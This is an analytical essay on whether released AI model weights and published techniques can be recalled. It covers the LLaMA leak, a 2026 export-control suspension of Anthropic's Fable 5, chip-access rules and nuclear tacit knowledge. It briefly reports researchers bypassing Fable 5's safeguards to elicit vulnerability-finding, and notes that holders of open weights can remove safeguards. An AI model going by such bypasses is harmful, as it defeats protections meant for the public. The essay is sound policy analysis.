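# Irreversible diffusion of AI capabilities and the choices left to later generations

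## What is being released, and what it means to be unable to take it back

Irreversible diffusion is the spread of an AI model, method or ability to so many independent holders that nobody can end its use. Some AI developers run their systems only on machines they control, while others publish them for anyone to copy. A developer who publishes a system also makes that choice for people who have no say in it, such as next year's regulators or people born in 2080. The question is whether this gives the developer a reason for caution beyond the ordinary reasons for avoiding harm.

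The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose AI, a term the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as producing text, images or computer code. Here, *recall* means ending all use of something already released. This standard is hard to meet because taking a model off the main download sites makes it harder to find but doesn't stop people from using existing copies. *Withholding* means keeping a model or technique from general access, for a time or indefinitely.

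### Weights, techniques and capabilities

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that there are billions of them, and that anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public. A hosted model is one that users can reach only through servers run by its developer or a licensed provider. Anthropic's Claude is hosted. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is open-weight, and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also offer open-weight models. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model is like a helper, and that some companies control all your dealings with the helper while others let you take it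 home.

The developer of a hosted model can ban an account, alter the model or switch it off. Once the weights are on a user's own hardware, the developer has trouble even seeing what the user does with them. Open-weight models also benefit users because they tend to be cheaper and easier to adapt. The policy dispute over them is ongoing. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while acknowledging that such models carry "real and distinct risks".

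Techniques and capabilities can spread as well as weights. A *technique* is a method that its inventors can describe in a paper and others can apply to their own models. One example is inference-time scaling, which Bengio and colleagues describe as letting a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The idea isn't contained in any particular file, but someone who has read about it still has to make it work, which may require know-how that no paper spells out. A *capability* is what people can get done, such as finding a flaw in software. It may rest on downloaded weights, a technique, a hosted service or a mixture of these. People keep a capability after losing any single model as long as they have a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them roughly the same capability.

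A developer can publish a model's weights and keep the training method secret, or publish the method and keep the weights. A capability can also reach many people even if nobody has released either. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. Presumably many of them use hosted models, which a company could withdraw at any time. Diffusion in the strict sense begins when no single actor controls the people who have the weights or the method. The claim that "AI has already spread" is therefore too vague to support an argument about permanence, because it doesn't specify what has spread or who could still stop it.

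### Is everything irreversible?

Every choice is irreversible in the sense that time runs one way. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon when he could have been working, and who cannot get those hours back. If "irreversible" means only this, it applies equally to releasing a model and to refusing to release one, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

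Sunstein answers that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. Any act is irreversible by definition if it is described narrowly enough, as exactly what someone did on a particular day. If a new highway occupies its land in May, nothing can later change that fact, but the government can still tear the highway up. People who worry about irreversible harm to the environment mean a large and permanent (or nearly permanent) change in conditions. Even such a change justifies much precaution only if it is for the worse and big enough to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but does not call for a special principle of precaution.

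The political theorist Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, also addresses the objection that the notion of irreversibility is empty because all processes are irreversible. He grants that they are in a certain sense, but argues that a sensible conception of irreversibility avoids the problem. In an earlier lecture, *Irreversible Losses*, Spiekermann (2019) notes that filling in a local pond may be just as irreversible as losing the Great Barrier Reef, yet people mind it far less. Explaining what is bad about losing the reef therefore requires not only its permanence but also some account of what later people will value, and nobody knows which conceptions of the good distant generations will choose to live by. Spiekermann counts that ignorance as part of the case against irreversible loss, because such a loss narrows the options of people whose values we cannot predict.

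For a definition precise enough to apply, the most useful source is probably Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, who wanted one under which some changes are irreversible and others are not. Their solution is to make irreversibility relative to a party. A change is irreversible for that party if it meets all of these conditions:

- the party can expect the effects to last for its lifetime or longer;
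- it lacks the capacities and resources to undo them and cannot acquire them;
- the effects include the destruction of something that it has reason to regard as having no substitute, or the creation of something that it has reason to regard as having no functional equivalent.

A new law can be irreversible for a citizen but reversible for the government that passed it. When Tanzania leased land to foreign investors for 99 years, the change was irreversible for the smallholders who farmed there, though perhaps not for the country. Pols and Romijn call a change universally irreversible only if all of humanity, acting together, could not reverse it.

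This carries over to AI fairly well. If a company cannot recall its own published weights, that shows only the limits of the company's power, and whether many governments acting together could do better is a separate question. The condition about destruction and creation needs a slight adjustment, since publishing weights adds copies without destroying any file. It does, however, end the situation in which somebody could still decide who runs the model. Pols and Romijn also allow for harm by creation, such as nuclear waste. So a release is irreversible for a given party when that party cannot, over the period that matters to it, end the use of what was released and restore the control that existed before.

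Pols and Romijn also require that the change depart clearly from a stable status quo. If the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and only killing the tigers would save the antelopes, something irreversible will happen either way, so irreversibility gives no reason to prefer one course to the other. Applying the definition to a model therefore requires asking what would have happened without the release.

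### Degrees

Environmental scientists use the word "irreversible" often but loosely. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) identified 91 articles in which reversibility or irreversibility played a substantive role, and about three quarters of them gave no explicit definition. The paper separates a categorical sense, in which no return is possible (extinction is the standard case), from a relative sense, in which a change is irreversible on some timescale. Melted ice, for example, may return over geological time, but not soon enough to help people living on the coast now.

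Sunstein likewise suspects that reversibility is a continuum with no sharp line, so we should ask how much it would cost to reverse an effect. For AI, it helps to distinguish three points on that continuum.

Some changes cannot be undone, however much anyone spends. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) mentions a related kind of loss, where some repair is possible but outsiders can never know whether it is enough. This seems to apply when the holder of a model promises that he has deleted his only copy.

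Other changes could be undone in principle, but only with more expense or intrusion than anyone will accept. Reluctance can also keep people from reversing a decision, even when they are physically able to. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, on American projects that went ahead without a proper environmental assessment. Breyer worried in part that officials are less willing to abandon a project that is nearly complete than one that has only begun, so a late assessment may change nothing.

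People can undo some changes only after the damage has happened. A city can clean its air, but that won't bring back the people the pollution killed. Similarly, even if governments managed to suppress every copy of a model five years after its release, they could not undo what people had already done with it.

"Irreversible" does not mean "bad" at any of these points. Buhr and colleagues observe that in environmental research the word has come to imply a judgment, so calling a change irreversible sounds like a warning. This easily happens in discussions of AI too. Yet Pols and Romijn count education among irreversible changes, and education is generally an improvement.

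### Two kinds of permanent loss

People who object that a loss is irreversible may be objecting to either of two things, and the main purpose of Sunstein's essay is to distinguish them.

One is the loss of flexibility. Here Sunstein draws on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined authorities deciding whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cutting, at a time when they cannot yet assess the costs and benefits. Felling the trees ends the choice, and leaving them standing keeps it open. If better information is on its way, it is worth paying something to be able to use it. Sunstein calls the extra payment an "irreversibility premium", and thinks that the reasoning suits climate change best. (Economists call the gain from being able to use later information quasi-option value, and its size depends on conditions that may or may not hold.)

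The other is the loss of something unique. When a species of tiger dies out, people lose something that money and other goods do not replace, and they do not feel the loss as a sum of money or an option on one. Sunstein adds that this does not make such things infinitely valuable, since people trade them against other goods all the time. Uniqueness does not imply any particular policy, but whoever makes the trade should understand what they are trading. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applies both ideas to public health and medicine, so they are not limited to environmental law.

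The argument from flexibility fits AI more naturally than the argument from uniqueness, since model weights can be copied and release multiplies the copies. Still, one could see a world in which very few people can make a certain weapon as a unique good that no later arrangement would quite replace. The distinction matters because the argument from flexibility depends on there being something to learn and someone who will act on it, while the argument from uniqueness would hold even if nobody learned anything more. Both arguments can also favor release. Sunstein stresses that all the options in a decision often involve irreversible losses (money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either), and refusing to publish a model may also cause permanent losses.

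### Who comes after

"Later generations" here means people who inherit a decision without having taken part in it. That covers two very different groups.

Some of those affected by a release are the governments, firms and voters of next year, or of five years from now. Nearly all of these people are already alive, so a developer could ask them what they want, and they can object, bargain or vote for a ban. Others have not been born. *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice* (Doorn, 2025) considers a proposal to dam the North Sea at both ends against rising sea levels, which would leave future generations a freshwater lake in place of a sea. Fair procedure normally means giving those affected a voice, and Doorn, a philosopher, points out that this cannot straightforwardly work for people who do not exist yet. Reserved seats in parliament or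 independent offices might represent them, but these still start from present values, and values change. Doorn concludes that we should look at the options we leave people. She is less troubled by irreversible consequences where compensation is possible or new opportunities arise than where they only reduce what later people can do.

An argument that works for one of these groups may fail for the other. If a developer held a model back for twelve months to finish its safety tests, next year's government would have the results when it made its decision. People in 2120 would gain from the delay only if it changed something that lasted until their time. Conversely, a duty to speak for those who cannot speak for themselves clearly applies to the unborn but hardly applies to a minister who takes office in the spring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* identifies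 whether justice can bind the living to future people at all as one of the field's central questions.

Permanence means different things to today's governments and to later generations. Buhr and colleagues cite climate research that distinguishes a "political" time horizon of decades from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A model that circulates for ten years is effectively permanent for a government with a four-year term. That particular set of weights probably matters little to people a century from now, but it matters to them whether the capability, or something people did with it, still affects their lives.

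### The argument for special caution

The argument runs as follows.

1. Diffusion is beyond recall. Once a model, technique or capability has spread to holders whom no single actor controls, nobody can end its use.
2. Diffusion removes options that later people would otherwise have had. (The name for this is foreclosure.)
3. Later people have a claim to those options.
4. Later people would choose with better information than present actors have.
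5. Withholding is easier to reverse than diffusion, because whoever has held something back can still publish it.
6. So present actors have a special reason for caution before they release.

The word "special" in the conclusion is deliberate. The six steps are meant to give a reason not to release a model that would hold even if present actors were quite unsure whether the release would do harm. This reason is additional to the one that anyone already has if they think a model will help people commit crimes, which doesn't depend on later generations or on permanence.

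Each premise of the argument must also hold for the same released thing and the same people who inherit it. It would be a mistake to show that nobody can recall published weights, that next year's regulators will know more than today's, and that the unborn have a claim on us, and then combine these results as if they concerned one case.

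## Why released model weights cannot be called back

The argument for special caution starts from the premise that nobody can end the use of something that has diffused. This premise is easiest to check for model weights, because they are files, and people have long experience of trying to remove files from the internet. It holds up well for the files, but less well for what they let people do, which also depends on hardware, rival models and how well other people defend themselves.

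### From upload to modified descendants

Until a developer uploads a model's weights, it can keep them private, share them with a few testers or change its mind about releasing them. A state can also step in before release by requiring a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, included a control on advanced model weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The US government never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

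Developers usually upload model weights to a hosting site such as Hugging Face or GitHub. Deleting the file withdraws the weights only if no outsider has downloaded it. The host may know how many people downloaded the file, but it can't know what happened to each copy. A developer can ask people to identify themselves before downloading, but this helps only if every approved person keeps the file private.

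Then people mirror the file by putting it on other sites or sharing it by torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of the file directly to one another without a central server. A host can remove the mirrors on its own machines, and a state can order the hosts within its territory to do so. Bengio and colleagues regard removal from the main platforms as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. Takedowns can also lapse. If a user contests a copyright claim, GitHub restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the owner has gone to court, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*.

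Other copies are on private drives, some on machines with no network connection. Neither the developer nor any host can delete or disable these. A state could make possession a crime and search people's premises, but it would need to know where to look. The threat of punishment would probably persuade most companies to delete their copies, but it would have less effect on someone who wanted the model to commit a crime.

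Finally, people train the model further on their own data, or compress it to run on cheaper machines, and save the result as a new file under a new name. A host that searches for exact copies of the original will miss these modified versions. Hosts can write terms of service that let them remove models modified for harmful purposes, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, but they have to recognise such a model first. Developers who build on open weights also inherit the original's flaws, so a fault discovered three years after release may by then be part of products whose makers have never heard of it.

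Correcting a fault in a released model is almost as hard as recalling the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. People who hold the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues hedge most of their findings, but they state plainly that once weights are public, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

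Suppose that 1,000 people hold a copy of a model's weights, and that each deletes it with probability 0.99, independently of the others. That is far higher compliance than any government could expect. Even so, the chance that all the copies disappear is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and on average ten copies survive. For an even chance of removing every copy, each holder would have to delete theirs with a probability of about 0.9993.

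Real holders do not decide independently. A new law might lead most of them to delete their copies, which would improve the odds of complete deletion, but a single person determined to keep the file reduces those odds to zero. Even destroying 99 percent of the copies would achieve little, because anyone who holds one of the rest can replace them all in an afternoon. By contrast, if police destroyed 99 percent of a country's illegal rifles, replacing them would take a factory.

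### Meta and the LLaMA leak

The best-known attempt to retrieve leaked weights followed Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023. The largest version of this language model had 65 billion parameters (individual weights). Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence for noncommercial research. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link on the message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. CyberScoop reported that the file was soon available through various torrents and that someone had submitted a request on Meta's own GitHub page to add a torrent link there.

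Meta did not deny the leak. It defended its practice of sharing models with researchers and began sending takedown requests. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which a contractor sent to GitHub on 20 March, named a repository called llama-dl. GitHub disabled the repository and all its forks (copies made by other users), a total of 403 repositories. These contained a script for downloading LLaMA, not the model itself, so disabling them did not affect the weights already on people's computers. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told his own users about the takedown and cautioned them against uploading the weights.

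In June two American senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. Hawley's press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), quotes their complaint that the full model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* reports that they also told Zuckerberg that once such models were public, bad actors would always have access to them. VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was by then working on a commercially usable successor, and the company has since published the weights of several generations of Llama for anyone to download.

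The LLaMA leak did not test what a determined government could do, let alone several governments together. Meta used takedown notices, which cost little to send, and it seems to have lost interest in containing the model within months. A long campaign in the courts might also have failed, because it isn't settled that copyright protects numbers produced by training.

In other respects, though, Meta was well placed. It learned of the leak within days, had the support of one of the largest hosting sites, and had first given the weights only to a limited group of vetted recipients. But the arithmetic that makes deletion hopeless also weakens vetting. If a company gives a file to 1,000 people who are each 99 percent likely to keep it private, somebody will almost certainly share it.

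### Anthropic and the suspension of Fable 5

Three years later the American government cut off all users' access to a model in a single evening. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two hosted versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

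On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody but kept its older models online. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

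The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed that this was serious, but it trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the main one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order, and everyone who returned to it got the new safeguard whether they wanted it or not.

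While it lasted, this was a full recall. Anthropic spoke of "recalling a commercial model" when it objected to the order. The recall worked because outsiders had only ever had access to the model's answers, not its weights. If someone had copied the weights of Fable 5 on 11 June, the order of 12 June would not have affected that copy. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

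The particular ability that had worried the government also remained available after the model was withdrawn. Anthropic ran the same tests on other models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot that no order could have switched off. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it makes the order look pointless. But Anthropic also says Mythos 5 has offensive abilities that no other model matches, and those did go offline. So the order suspended only the capabilities for which people had no substitute.

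The suspension alarmed customers, above all in Europe. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported that it confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch". Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described it as another step towards normalising such cut-offs. Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, that almost nobody had taken the possibility seriously until that weekend, and that European businesses had no ready alternative. Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers. Some had built the models into their own software, so the interruption could affect people who had perhaps never heard of Fable 5.

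Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, thought that the damage to customers' trust could not be undone, and reported that many more American companies were now talking about open models. The most capable of these are Chinese, which worries Western firms for other reasons. Companies that talk about open models may not switch to them. Birchall cites a survey in which 43 percent of organisations still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty when deciding where to run their AI. But customers who fear losing a model overnight have a reason to prefer one that nobody can take away, so each recall may push some of them towards open models.

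### A surviving file and a usable model

Stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and running the largest models is expensive. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes the company's figure of 2.8 trillion parameters, about 43 times as many as the largest LLaMA. At one byte per parameter, the whole model takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on an ordinary desktop hard drive.

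Running it is much harder, because the weights have to sit in the fast memory of specialised chips. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of this memory, so just holding K3 in this format would take 20 of them and leave almost no working space. Moonshot's design sends each piece of text through only 16 of 896 "experts", or specialised parts of the network. This saves a great deal of computation but much less memory, since the model may use any expert next. Tom's Hardware notes that organisations may now run K3 without Moonshot's cloud service, but will need a serious investment in hardware.

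For now, a person who has only K3's weights can do little with them. A company with its own data centre can run the model, and so can anyone able to rent a few dozen chips for a day. Nobody can recall the weights, but many people will use the model through a company that runs it for them, and a government can find and regulate such companies. It cannot regulate the use of smaller models this way, because people can run them without such a company. At one byte per parameter, the largest LLaMA takes up 65 gigabytes and fits on a single H200.

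The cost of running a given file also tends to fall as chips and software improve, though how fast is hard to say. Kahn passes on a report that engineers at OpenAI had more than halved the cost of running the company's models, but the report relied on one unnamed source and gave no details of the method. It also concerned a company tuning its own systems, and other people may not be able to apply the same improvements to a model they have downloaded. The pace matters a lot over longer periods. If running a model costs $1,000 a day now and the cost halves every two years, it will be about $31 a day in ten years. If the cost halves every five years, it will be $250. Either way, more people can afford to run the same file as it ages, even if no one releases anything new.

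Better models appear, often quickly. K3 overtook GLM-5.2, a rival Chinese open-weight model then only about a month old, when Moonshot announced it. Hardly anyone would choose the 2023 LLaMA for serious work today. People usually cite this turnover to argue that releases matter less than they seem to at the time, and they are partly right.

Released models do become obsolete in contests. Someone who uses a model to get spam past a filter has to beat whoever maintains the filter, and will fail more and more often if the maintainers have newer models. Many other uses involve no opponent. A model that could translate a letter or explain a piece of chemistry in 2023 can do it equally well in 2033, even if better models exist. In these cases, "obsolete" means only that people have a better substitute. Recalling the old weights would achieve little by then, but the capability will have spread further.

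Defences can make a fixed ability less useful, which obsolescence can't do. Once programmers have fixed a software flaw and users have installed the fix, a model that can find that flaw no longer helps an attacker. Kahn describes security teams as eager to get Mythos 5 so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models. In July 2026 he guessed that some open model would be able to combine several weaknesses into a working attack within months. If he is right, defenders have a short head start, and it helps only the organisations that install the fixes.

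Outside software, defences are more uneven. Bengio and colleagues sort protective measures by whether they prevent a shock, keep essential services going during it, help society recover or leave it less vulnerable next time. Their examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, keeping offline backups and stockpiling vaccines. Some measures are well developed, such as the procedures that companies follow after a cyberattack, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are still immature. They found little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work against harms from AI, and they regard the balance between attack and defence as uncertain. It would therefore be rash to assume either that society will adapt to any given release within a few years or that the danger on the day of release will last as long as the file does.

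### Hosting, chips and rented computing

If large models need data centres, a state that cannot find the copies can still try to control the machines that run them. It might start with the companies that offer open-weight models as a service, or with those that use them. Tom's Hardware reports that the release of K3 revived calls for the United States to restrict access to foreign models, and Kahn mentions suggestions that the government might stop American firms from using Chinese ones. Such a ban would work on a bank or a hospital, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but would do much less to stop criminals who run the model on their own equipment.

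An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 is the most ambitious attempt so far to control computing power after it has left the country. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had previously advised that merely providing computing capacity did not fall under its regulations.

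According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new control requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulations' measure of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country in the regulations' group D:5. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing the technology site TechCrunch, lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries in that group, and equates the threshold with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. BIS counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several sites.

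The rule also covers chips that are already installed, which is its most important feature for the question of permanence. A foreign data centre needs authorisation if it starts to serve restricted companies above the threshold, even though its chips have not moved. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that operators who already provide such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers include restricted companies and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. BIS also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a heightened risk that the chips will end up with someone else. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control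 Issue* (2026) mentions an exemption for shop and social media recommendation systems that contain no generative models.

So a government can make a model harder to run years after its release, without finding any copies. Accounts of open weights that stop at "nobody can delete them" leave out this form of control. But this rule would do little to stop anybody from using K3. Holding one copy of the model takes 20 chips, so a restricted company could run 37 copies and stay below the rule's threshold of 750 chips. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on which model it runs or why. A French company could rent 10,000 chips to run K3 for its own purposes without needing a licence under the rule.

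Data centres currently only have to find out who their customers are. To use the rule to recall one model, a government would have to make them find out which weights those customers are running. Inspecting what people do on rented machines would be far more intrusive, and would miss every model small enough to run in an office.

The rule's future is also uncertain, because it is an interim measure open to public comment until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to act. Also, not all AI chips come from American companies. BIS warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips risks violating American regulations, but enforcing this inside China would be difficult.

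### How permanent is a release?

"Permanent" makes one claim about what people can do and another about how long something will last. The first is better supported. In Pols and Romijn's sense, publishing weights is irreversible for the developer once a stranger has a copy, and no plausible effort by a hosting site changes that. A single state can do somewhat more. It can end most open and lawful use on its own territory and raise the cost of large-scale use elsewhere, but it could not end all use, or know if it had. No one knows what all the major states could do together, because they have never tried. They could probably make a large model rare, but the ease of copying suggests that they could not be confident of eliminating it.

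Released weights will not necessarily last forever. Hard drives fail, and files become unreadable when nobody maintains the software that opens them. A model survives for decades only if people keep copying it, and they may not bother with one that is slow, weak and forgotten. Many of today's open-weight models may well disappear through neglect, but nobody can ensure that a dangerous one will be among them.

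How much people can do with the surviving copies depends on conditions that will keep changing. Cheaper hardware makes an old model easier to use, better defences make it less useful for harm, and newer open models make it redundant. Later governments have some influence over these conditions, for example through what they spend on defence and how they regulate data centres. After a release, they can no longer ensure that nobody outside the developer's control has the model. They can still limit what people do with it in other ways, but nobody can estimate well on the day of the release how burdensome those limits will be.

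## Whether published techniques can be forgotten

A published technique seems even harder to take back than a set of weights, since it survives in libraries and in the memory of everyone who has used it. But the unwritten know-how that people need to apply it can be lost. Two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh have developed this argument furthest, claiming that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented".

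### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it without meeting. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on by practice and that is not fully written down. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain. Children learn it by practice rather than from a list of instructions. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis traces the idea to the chemist Michael Polanyi, who put it as "we can know more than we can tell".

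In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi, MacKenzie explains why explicit knowledge is more permanent than skills. Explicit knowledge that many people have copied will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but skills decay when nobody practises them and die out if the last practitioners train no successors. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of knapping flint, but they had no instructions to follow and can't be sure they work the way the original knappers did.

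In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, in an "important (though qualified) sense", if building them takes tacit knowledge as well as physics. If everyone stopped designing and making bombs for long enough (perhaps two generations), the people with that knowledge would die without passing it on. Their successors would have the diagrams but would have to reinvent much of the rest. Many people think that nuclear weapons are here for good because the physics is public, but MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that this follows only if the physics is enough to build one.

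### Los Alamos, the designers and the copies

Part of the evidence comes from the first atomic bomb. By early 1943 physicists understood the principles well, and Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. Robert Oppenheimer, who became its director, had thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. This shows that knowing nuclear physics was not enough to build a bomb, though MacKenzie concedes that some of the missing knowledge may have been explicit and come from other fields, such as metallurgy.

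He and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that explicit knowledge had not replaced experience, even though by the late 1980s they had computer programs of up to a million lines that simulated an explosion. They described the programs as approximations and said it took experience to know when to trust them. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapon design and failed because the subject was "too dynamic". A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and one interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers.

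These witnesses had a motive to stress their own judgment. A ban on nuclear testing was under discussion, and some of them opposed it because, they argued, designers need tests to keep their skills. However, neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who had most reason to defend the programs, denied the role of tacit knowledge. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the witnesses had worked on sophisticated weapons, so their experience may not apply to simple ones.

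The remaining evidence is the record of other countries, for which MacKenzie gives these approximate dates:

| Country | Work began | First test | Help from earlier bomb designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Documents from a spy at Los Alamos |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | More than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No significant personal contact |
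| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, but little on design |

Every later nuclear weapons programme took longer than the first, including the Soviet and British ones, which set out to copy an American bomb. British veterans of Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". In 1944 British planners imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for all atomic energy work. By 1952 more than 1,000 were working on the weapon alone, and the bomb they produced differed from the one they had meant to copy. According to American officials, China later gave Pakistan a proven design, but Pakistan still needed several years to master it.

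The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because each of these countries also had to produce its own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium a bomb needs. Nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. All the first tests abroad also seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the craft is so hard to learn without a teacher.

The Livermore laboratory in California comes closer to isolating the effect of know-how. When it opened in 1952, it had access to the American stock of fissile material and the files of Los Alamos, yet its first two tests, in 1953, failed. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so the failures may have been due to ambition as much as inexperience.

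### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the American government began testing how far explicit knowledge could take someone. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, which then included Livermore, hired three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and asked them to design a nuclear weapon. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) names them as D.A. Dobson, D.N. Pipkorn and R.W. Selden, and notes that they had little to no experience of nuclear physics. The project's name refers to the question of which country would be the last, or "nth", to get the bomb.

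The three could use only unclassified sources and began in the university library. They had no test site. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how they instead wrote down each experiment they wanted, and an intermediary took the description to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. In 1967, after three years of part-time work, they submitted a design. A weapons designer eventually told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. According to the National Security Archive, the official conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

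This is strong evidence against the idea that only an apprentice of experienced designers can design a bomb, but weaker evidence against uninvention, because nobody built it. Much of the tacit knowledge in the British and Soviet programmes concerned making the parts, which these physicists never had to do. They also received answers from some of the world's most experienced designers, whereas a real newcomer would have to set up each experiment and work out whether to believe the result.

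Dobson thought that their big advantage over the wartime scientists was knowing that a bomb could work. People who had lived without nuclear weapons for two generations would know this too. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this as one limit on their argument, because knowing that a task is possible encourages people to persist and helps them see where to concentrate. They add that people can learn some of the relevant skills in the nuclear power industry and in conventional weapons work, and that a crude device might need much less skill than any that governments have tried to build. In their 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they observe that South Africa took this simpler approach to some extent.

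### Forgetting as delay

Given these concessions, uninvention amounts to a delay of uncertain length. Dennis reaches a similar view in an article for an American intelligence journal. A state that lacks tacit knowledge will probably not have to give up, but it will fail more often at first, spend more and take longer. MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and may add some stability. The delay is most useful if other governments are watching, because they might detect an attempt to rebuild the weapons before it succeeds.

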